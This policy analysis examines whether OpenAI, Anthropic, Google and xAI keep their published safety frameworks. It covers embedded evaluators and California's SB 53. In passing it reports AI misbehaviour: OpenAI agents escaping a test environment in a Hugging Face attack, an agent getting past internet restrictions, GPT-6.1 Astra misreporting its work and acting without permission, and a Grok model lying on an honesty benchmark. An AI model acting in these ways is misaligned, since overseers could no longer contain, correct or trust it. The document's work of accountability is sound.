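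OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The table gives the terms for four of the arrangements at the two companies.

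| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors | No approval needed; METR can publicly question redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The biological and chemical chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow | Needs approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, data and staff, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
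| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and staff, for six weeks | Cannot publish results on models used only internally |

#### How far the access goes

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

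These limits matter because staff may know about problems that don't appear in the data. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what was left out.

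Fear of dismissal may also make employees less willing to tell outside evaluators about problems. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever account is right.

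Anthropic's terms for METR are stronger, though redactions could still limit what the public learns. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the hidden text. In a separate project, METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's pace, redactions covered most of the key evidence. METR's future reports under the embedded arrangement will show whether the new terms make much difference.

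#### Who pays and who chooses

In its October announcement, Anthropic said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR comes close to this standard because it takes no payment for its risk assessments. But companies give it model access and computing credits, which it uses for both research and evaluations, and it would lose much of its ability to do this work if they stopped cooperating.

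Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, has closer commercial ties to the company. Anthropic will pay it directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has many other clients, so it may not need Anthropic's money to survive, but it could still lose a valuable partner if it writes a harsh report.

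*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. A shared fund could pay evaluators even after they criticised a company. But it wouldn't solve the whole problem if each company could still choose its evaluator and decide what that evaluator may see.

### Checking procedure and checking risk

Most tests and outside reviews assess how dangerous the models are or how well particular safeguards work. A compliance review would check whether a company followed its own framework, and the two can reach different conclusions.

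Suppose a framework requires a biology trial before release, written approval from a named officer, and a classifier that screens every conversation. A compliance reviewer would check the trial's dates, the signed approval and the classifier's logs. All three could be in order even if the trial was far too small to detect a doubling of novices' success rate. A company might also skip the trial and release a model that turns out to be harmless. A reviewer who looked only at risk might be satisfied, but the company would still have broken its promise.

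Compliance is often easier to establish, because records can show whether something happened. But a compliance review is only as useful as the framework it checks. If a company has promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the reviewer must either accept the company's view of what is sufficient or assess the risk independently.

After its 2025 pilot, METR argued that outsiders should make their own assessments as well as check a developer's claims, because they might consider different dangers. In October 2026, it proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Those terms would also suit a compliance review, since staff can say whether a written procedure was only a formality.

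Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists verifying that a company "is keeping its safety commitments" as one use of embedded evaluators. When thezvi discussed Anthropic's August Risk Report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the report, although METR later reviewed two sections. Unless a law requires an audit, a company can decide whether to invite one and what it covers. G42 is unusual in promising an annual external audit.

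thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. To check this for the Preparedness Framework, a reviewer would need the dates and results of OpenAI's tests, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a record of what leadership decided.

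## Whether companies did what they had written

A reviewer with access to a company's records could check whether it had followed its framework. Other outsiders have to compare the promise with what the company publishes, sells and admits. They can do this in five steps:

1. Quote the clause exactly, from the version in force on the day. Critics and journalists often paraphrase a clause as firmer than it is.
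2. Name the observable, which is something an outsider would see if the company had kept the promise, or had broken it.
3. Search the public record for it, including system cards, change logs, company statements and court papers.
4. Hear the company's explanation, and check whether it gave the same explanation before anyone complained.
5. State what remains undecided and what evidence would settle it.

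Outsiders cannot verify many of these promises. If a company promises to "consider" expert advice, for example, they can't tell whether it did. A missing document is evidence of a breach only if the company promised to publish it.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's Senate Bill 53 at least three times that year. The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The group alleged that OpenAI had released models without assessments it had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

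In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the framework's four risk categories, because it considers its approach to that danger exploratory. It also doesn't list separate safeguards for each tier. This is looser than Forlini's description of the framework as a promise to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, with different safeguards for each tier.

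Other sentences in the document are firmer. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm in the other three categories: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also writes that when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". A reader could fairly expect OpenAI to have considered a loss-of-control tier for every new model the framework covers.

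It is less clear that OpenAI promised to publish the tier. It records its results in a Safety and Security Model Report and says that it also publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches. Those details could include a tier or only test results. Readers can therefore check whether OpenAI published an account, around the time of launch, of how it assessed loss of control. The clearest account would state the tier.

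Forlini reports that OpenAI gave no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Instead, it reported results under the older Preparedness Framework. The two frameworks overlap, so an outsider can sometimes work out the tier.

| Category | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | What OpenAI published for Astra | Can an outsider work out the tier? |
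|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | A Critical rating under the Preparedness Framework | Yes, probably Tier 3, which has much the same definition as Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Preparedness Framework results | Largely, for biology, because Tiers 2 and 3 match High and Critical |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No tier | There is no tier to work out |
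| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | Alignment tests, but no tier | No |

The allegation is therefore strongest for loss of control. A loss-of-control tier would also have given the public new information, because Astra's Critical rating for cyberattacks doesn't show whether it meets the criteria for Tier 2. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can do the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning.

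OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law and repeated that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. That explains why the system cards follow the older framework, but OpenAI did not say in its reply where a reader could find the loss-of-control assessment, which the Midas Project had asked about.

OpenAI could give a better answer by pointing to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It covers tests that give the model a tempting chance to misbehave, and tests of whether the model reasons about how it will be graded. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't show the model is reliable in every setting. Someone could reasonably call the test results "details" of a loss-of-control assessment, although OpenAI didn't present them that way.

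Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned a tier and kept it private, assessed the risk without using tiers, or never made the assessment described in the framework. The first two might be consistent with the framework's wording, but the third would be hard to defend. OpenAI says it documents why it considers each model's risks acceptable, so that document and the Model Report would probably show which of the three happened. Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they make under their frameworks, so staying silent could break the law even if the framework permits it.

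OpenAI could have prevented most of this dispute by adding one sentence to its framework: "The system card will state the model's tier for loss of control." Anyone could then have checked the Astra card against it on the day the card came out.

#### What California has done since

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in an attack on Hugging Face. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was already investigating OpenAI over the attack when his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September, and he sued on 16 November.

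The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

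The lawsuit and the Midas Project's complaint both concern loss of control, but the lawsuit may never resolve the complaint. Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and his main accusations are about containment and monitoring. A court could rule against OpenAI on all of them without deciding whether the company had to publish a risk tier. No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations.

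### The disputed clause on GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February 2026, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said in the system card that this was the first model it was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and was acting out of caution.

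The disputed clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires what Fortune (2026) calls "the safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project argued that a High cybersecurity rating triggers this requirement and that OpenAI didn't appear to have the safeguards in place.

OpenAI's system card supports part of the accusation. According to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI argued that it hadn't promised everything its critics thought it had, and didn't claim to have done all of it.

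*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

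Several critics rejected this reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The timing counts against OpenAI more than the wording does. OpenAI published its narrower reading when it released the model, so nobody outside the company could have known about the autonomy condition until then. A company that finds its own clause ambiguous can publish a correction before the next release that depends on it. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the company is explaining what it always meant or choosing the reading that lets it launch.

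It is still unsettled what the clause means and, because it concerns use by OpenAI's own staff, what OpenAI did inside the company. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. The attack makes that question more pressing but doesn't settle it, because safeguards can be in place and still fail.

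### Tests and system cards at Google and xAI

Google commits in its Frontier Safety Framework to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That increase seems material on any ordinary reading.

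According to Gallagher, when the Midas Project asked Google about new evaluations, Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Google later said it had also run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

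If Google carried out the further evaluations, it may have kept its promise, because the quoted clause requires evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them. The results and their dates would show whether Google tested the right model before 12 February. Google's two answers are also hard to reconcile, because it is unclear why it needed new evaluations if the old ones applied.

xAI made a more precise promise and came closer to a clear breach. By Gallagher's account, its August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI responded that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when the model acts on its own, as coding models often do.

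71.9 is above the threshold of 50, so whether xAI complied depends on whether the rule exempted coding models. If the exemption wasn't in the text when xAI released the model, xAI broke the rule as Gallagher describes it. xAI might also have cited the framework's "may utilize" wording, but that would have meant admitting that the threshold didn't commit it to anything.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the threshold makes sense only if it is the rate of lying.) That model passed, although it lied in almost half of the test cases. The company had kept a checkable promise that demanded very little.

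#### Missing and late documents

The easiest failure to notice is a missing system card, the document in which a company reports its safety tests of a model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and didn't publish a card until late August.

It is harder to say which promise either company broke. Google had agreed with the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, but the agreement set no deadline. Google also described the March release as experimental and said it would publish the card when the model became generally available. xAI hadn't signed the White House commitments, but at Seoul it had promised to be open about how it carried out its safety policies, with no deadline and with exceptions for sensitive information.

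These delays still matter to anyone relying on the documents. A card published six weeks after launch can't help a business decide at launch whether to adopt the model, and outside experts can't object to a weak test until the model is in use. A rule requiring companies to publish the card no later than the model's launch would make any delay a breach.

### How sixteen companies kept their White House commitments

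Which individual cases are known depends on who looked for them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments or joined later. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about its conduct.

The average score was just over 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where companies averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%, so the low average comes mostly from companies that disclosed nothing relevant.

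A company that scored zero may still have excellent security for its weights and say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. The study measures whether the public can see that a company kept its word, and for this commitment the public usually can't. Companies could disclose more without helping thieves much, for example by naming the auditor who checked their security and the standard they met.

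The White House commitments are also broader and vaguer than most safety frameworks, and cover topics such as watermarking and research on social risks. A high score on them is therefore only indirect evidence that a company follows its own framework. OpenAI's score of 83% predates its Frontier Governance Framework and all the models in the Midas Project's complaints.

### When companies held back

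Companies have also restricted, delayed or cancelled models. Such a decision is evidence that the company's framework works if the text required it. Otherwise, it reflects the company's judgement at the time, and the company could choose differently next time without breaking a commitment.

Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025 is the best example of a company following its safety framework. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't show this for biological weapons, so the policy required the stronger safeguards.

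Anthropic still had to reach that conclusion itself, and it had reasons not to. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as writing that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. With Opus 4, Anthropic accepted the more burdensome conclusion. But it didn't have to pause, so the case gives little evidence of what it would have done at a higher threshold.

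In September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, which triggered the Preparedness Framework's rules for Critical models, including a halt to further development. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the classification, but gave only a small group of testers its full cyber capabilities. The framework required some kind of safeguard, and OpenAI both chose this one and judged that it was enough. Outsiders can therefore confirm that OpenAI restricted access, but not that the restriction met the framework's standard.

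OpenAI also paused training twice after its agents escaped their restrictions. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning after the attack on Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

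Whether the framework requires a halt depends on a model's capabilities and the state of its safeguards, and it has no rule that an escape must stop training. Someone could argue that the September escape showed the safeguards for a Critical model to be inadequate, in which case the framework would require a halt. But OpenAI attributed the pause to the escape itself. By that account the pause was voluntary, and OpenAI was free to decide when to resume training.

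The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September was also OpenAI's own. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

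Neither of OpenAI's frameworks sets a limit on deception. OpenAI does say in its Frontier Governance Framework that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risks, including loss of control, exceed "acceptable risk levels". It could have cited this clause, but according to thezvi, Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users.

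That explanation makes the decision weaker evidence about safety commitments. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so a company with no safety framework might also have held the model back. The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI planned to train later models from the same base, and by December Gray Swan was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra. A harder test of the commitments would be a well-behaved model that customers wanted but that could help a few of them do great harm.

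Even so, these voluntary steps have some value. OpenAI announced the cancellation publicly and gave reasons that its rivals could use against it. If OpenAI releases a later model that scores worse than GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tests, outsiders can also ask why the later model met the bar. This would be much easier if OpenAI published the scores.

### How counting breaches can favour vague companies

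xAI faced an accusation over Grok Code Fast 1 because it had published a number. If it had promised only that its models would be "appropriately honest", it could have released the same model with the same score, and nobody could have shown a breach. Precise promises are the ones that outsiders can catch a company breaking, so a simple count of breaches can make the vaguest company look the most reliable.

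Suppose two companies make 20 promises each. The first has a 10% chance of breaking each promise, and outsiders can check all 20. The second has a 20% chance of breaking each one, but outsiders can check only two.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaking each promise | 10% | 20% |
| Promises outsiders can check | 20 | 2 |
| Breaches outsiders would expect to find | 2 | 0.4 |
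| Chance that outsiders find none | 12% | 64% |

The second company is twice as likely to break its word, but it is about five times as likely to have a clean public record. (The last row assumes that breaking one promise doesn't make breaking another more likely.)

The public record may already be skewed in this way. Gallagher describes failures at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, including the two companies whose written commitments scored highest in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The article describes none at Cohere, which scored lowest. Cohere may have kept all its commitments, or it may have promised too little for anyone to find a breach. It also attracts less scrutiny than the four larger developers, which release more models and have more critics reading their system cards.

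Companies can respond to this incentive by moving their firm promises out of the documents that others will check. Gallagher reports that shortly before Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the framework's requirements are easy to meet. The public would learn less from a perfect record under this framework than from a mixed record under the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy.

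The White House study has the opposite bias. It gives credit only for what companies disclose, so a company that discloses nothing scores zero, however well it behaves. OpenAI can come first in that study and also attract the most detailed accusations of broken promises because it publishes a great deal, which earns it credit and gives critics more to check.

A fairer record would list every promise a company had made and mark each as kept, broken or impossible to judge. In the invented example, the first company would typically have 18 promises kept and 2 broken. The second would have 18 that nobody could judge, and readers would see that its clean record covered only 2 promises. The record would also need to show how demanding each promise was, or xAI's 49% would count as much as keeping a difficult promise.

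## Whether the law can enforce published commitments

Documenting broken promises changes little unless someone outside the company can penalize it for them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, gives that power to the state's Attorney General. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, wanted to make AI companies' voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. But the law mostly enforces whatever each company chose to write, so the strictness of a company's legal duties depends largely on how firm its commitments are.

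### How SB 53 turns a company's text into a duty

The main duties apply to "large frontier developers". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law doesn't require companies to publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders can only estimate which models pass the threshold, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) pointed out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*.

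A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. Using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. Setting capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. Applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
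5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. Updating the framework
7. Protecting the weights of unreleased models
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. Making sure, through internal governance, that all this happens
10. Managing the risks of using its own models internally, including models that get round oversight

All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law's threshold is much lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which starts at thousands of people.

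A company has to address every subject, but it decides how much to promise on each. For example, it need only describe its approach to using third parties, and "we consult outside experts when we consider it useful" arguably meets that requirement. Brookings describes the law as requiring frameworks to include independent assessments, which is stronger than the statute's wording.

The company must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report, which can be part of a system card, must summarise the risk assessments the company made under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps the company took to follow the framework. Outsiders can compare the report with the framework, though the company may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full version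 for five years.

The public sees much less of what happens inside the company. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from public records requests.

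The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a company manages it, and about whether a large developer has complied with its framework. If a large developer skips a promised test and then announces that it followed its framework, the announcement is a separate violation from the skipped test. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption could protect a company that sincerely misread an unclear clause, such as the one OpenAI called ambiguous in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

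### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large developer can face a civil penalty for four kinds of failure: not publishing or sending a required document, making a banned statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with its own framework. The last of these makes the published commitments legally enforceable, but some summaries omit it, including the list of penalties in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

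The penalty depends on how severe the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, though a customer, rival or watchdog group that finds a breach can complain to the Attorney General's office.

The law protects some of the people most likely to notice hidden breaches. A company may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague that it has violated the law, which includes breaking its own framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to the company's retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it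 would have done the same without the report.

The statute's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing the group, and the Assembly's analysis shows that contractors lost their protection. A product engineer who learns of a skipped safety test is probably not covered. The criticism is somewhat too strong, though, because the statute preserves California's general whistleblower law for other employees who report violations. A more practical gap is that the statute doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators, even those who work inside the company.

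### What the statute leaves unclear

The statute caps the penalty at $1 million per violation but doesn't explain how to count violations. If a framework promises a biology trial before every release and the company releases four models without one, the Attorney General could count four violations and seek up to $4 million. The company might reply that it made a single decision to stop the trials and owes at most $1 million. If each day on sale counted as a separate violation, the company could owe up to $90 million for one model sold for 90 days.

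The answer determines whether the penalty matters to a large company. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

The statute also doesn't settle which text binds a company while it is changing its framework. The company must publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. It could therefore loosen a rule on 1 June, rely on the looser version on 10 June, and publish it on 30 June. Anyone who checked on 10 June would have read the old rule. The Attorney General could argue that a company must comply with the framework it has published. The statute also doesn't stop a company from weakening its framework, provided it publishes the new text and a reason.

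Other deadlines depend on undefined words. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies to define "discover" themselves, since the 15 days for reporting an incident start when the company discovers it. That could be when an automated monitor raises an alarm, or only weeks later, when the company's investigators agree on what happened.

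### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them another reason to make vague commitments. For example, in an October 2024 review of the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but each might have been a violation if SB 53 had been in force and applied to that policy. A company that had promised only "regular" testing would not have broken its commitment by finishing three days late.

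The Attorney General would probably ignore a three-day delay, and a court would have to consider how minor it was. But even a small legal risk could discourage a company from looking for its own lapses or publishing them. Anthropic later loosened its testing schedule without any threat of a penalty, so SB 53 strengthens an existing incentive to weaken commitments.

Companies may do no harm by dropping some promises. Discussing Anthropic's later decision to end its pause commitment, GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in its framework that it won't follow. If the threat of a penalty led companies to drop only those promises, their frameworks would be more accurate. But the threat also discourages promises that a company would keep 95% of the time, and these can be very useful.

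#### How far the required contents help

Defenders of the law can reply that it requires frameworks to cover certain topics. Publishing a framework that omits thresholds or internal use would itself be a violation. The ban on misleading statements also makes it risky for a company to publish a modest framework and then claim strict safeguards elsewhere.

These rules are better at making companies address a topic than at making them be specific about it. A company that writes "We assess whether our models could provide significant help with biological weapons" has addressed thresholds, but an outsider still doesn't know where the threshold is. California chose this light approach after its governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new law requires less content than SB 1047, has lower penalties and drops the annual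 audits.

There is a good argument against prescribing more. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A list of biology tests written into law in 2025 might already be out of date. This is a reason to let companies choose their tests, but a state could still require them to name the tests they chose.

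Regulators could use guidance to get companies to write more detailed frameworks, without a new law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53. For example, if the Attorney General announced that a threshold must name at least one test, most companies would probably comply rather than risk a lawsuit.

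Such guidance would be legally weak. The statute gives no agency express power to write binding rules on what frameworks must contain, so a court could reject the Attorney General's reading. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a federal law should let agencies set and enforce standards, including minimum safety measures, and should require companies to have reasonable safeguards. Under that requirement, a company couldn't defend a dangerous release by pointing out that its framework had promised very little.

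### Which of Anthropic's documents binds it

Anthropic's use of two documents tests how much of its safety commitments a company can keep beyond the law's reach. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic said this document would serve as its compliance framework for SB 53, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy".

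Anthropic has a legitimate reason to separate its voluntary policy from its SB 53 compliance documents. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and leaves the SB 53 definition to the compliance documents. A policy about threats to civilisation may be a poor place for rules about incidents that injure 51 people. A company may also want to try ambitious goals that it would never accept as legal duties.

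On Anthropic's account, the compliance framework binds it and the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't, but the statute makes this less certain. It defines a frontier AI framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and doesn't say that a company can choose which of its protocols count by how it labels them. The Attorney General could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy also fits the definition. Anthropic could answer that the policy uses a different meaning of catastrophic risk and that the law requires one framework, which the company has published. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

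If Anthropic is right, the law doesn't cover some of the company's firmest promises. The policy's deadline for Risk Reports was the only clause in the comparison of five companies' frameworks that could be fully checked, but the Attorney General couldn't penalise a late report unless the compliance framework contained the same deadline. Gallagher found that the compliance framework attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers.

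The law still applies in part to the voluntary policy, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic wrote in a Risk Report that it was monitoring all internal use when it wasn't, that could be a violation. A broken promise is harder to treat as a false statement, because the company may have meant to keep it when making it.

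Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months later, it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. It did so openly and gave its reasons, which is all SB 53 would have required even if the promise had been in Anthropic's compliance framework.

OpenAI's two documents raise a similar question, because Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* calls the newer one, the Frontier Governance Framework, voluntary. A law requiring each company to provide a short list of the documents and clauses it accepts as its framework under SB 53 would prevent most arguments of this kind.

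### Enforcement so far

Attorney General Rob Bonta doesn't appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. His November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws, and the Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI's framework remain allegations.

The lack of cases may reflect how new the law is. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (November 2025) reported that Bonta's office had only recently announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". By February 2026, the office was building its own expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. Wiener said that month that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls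 Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

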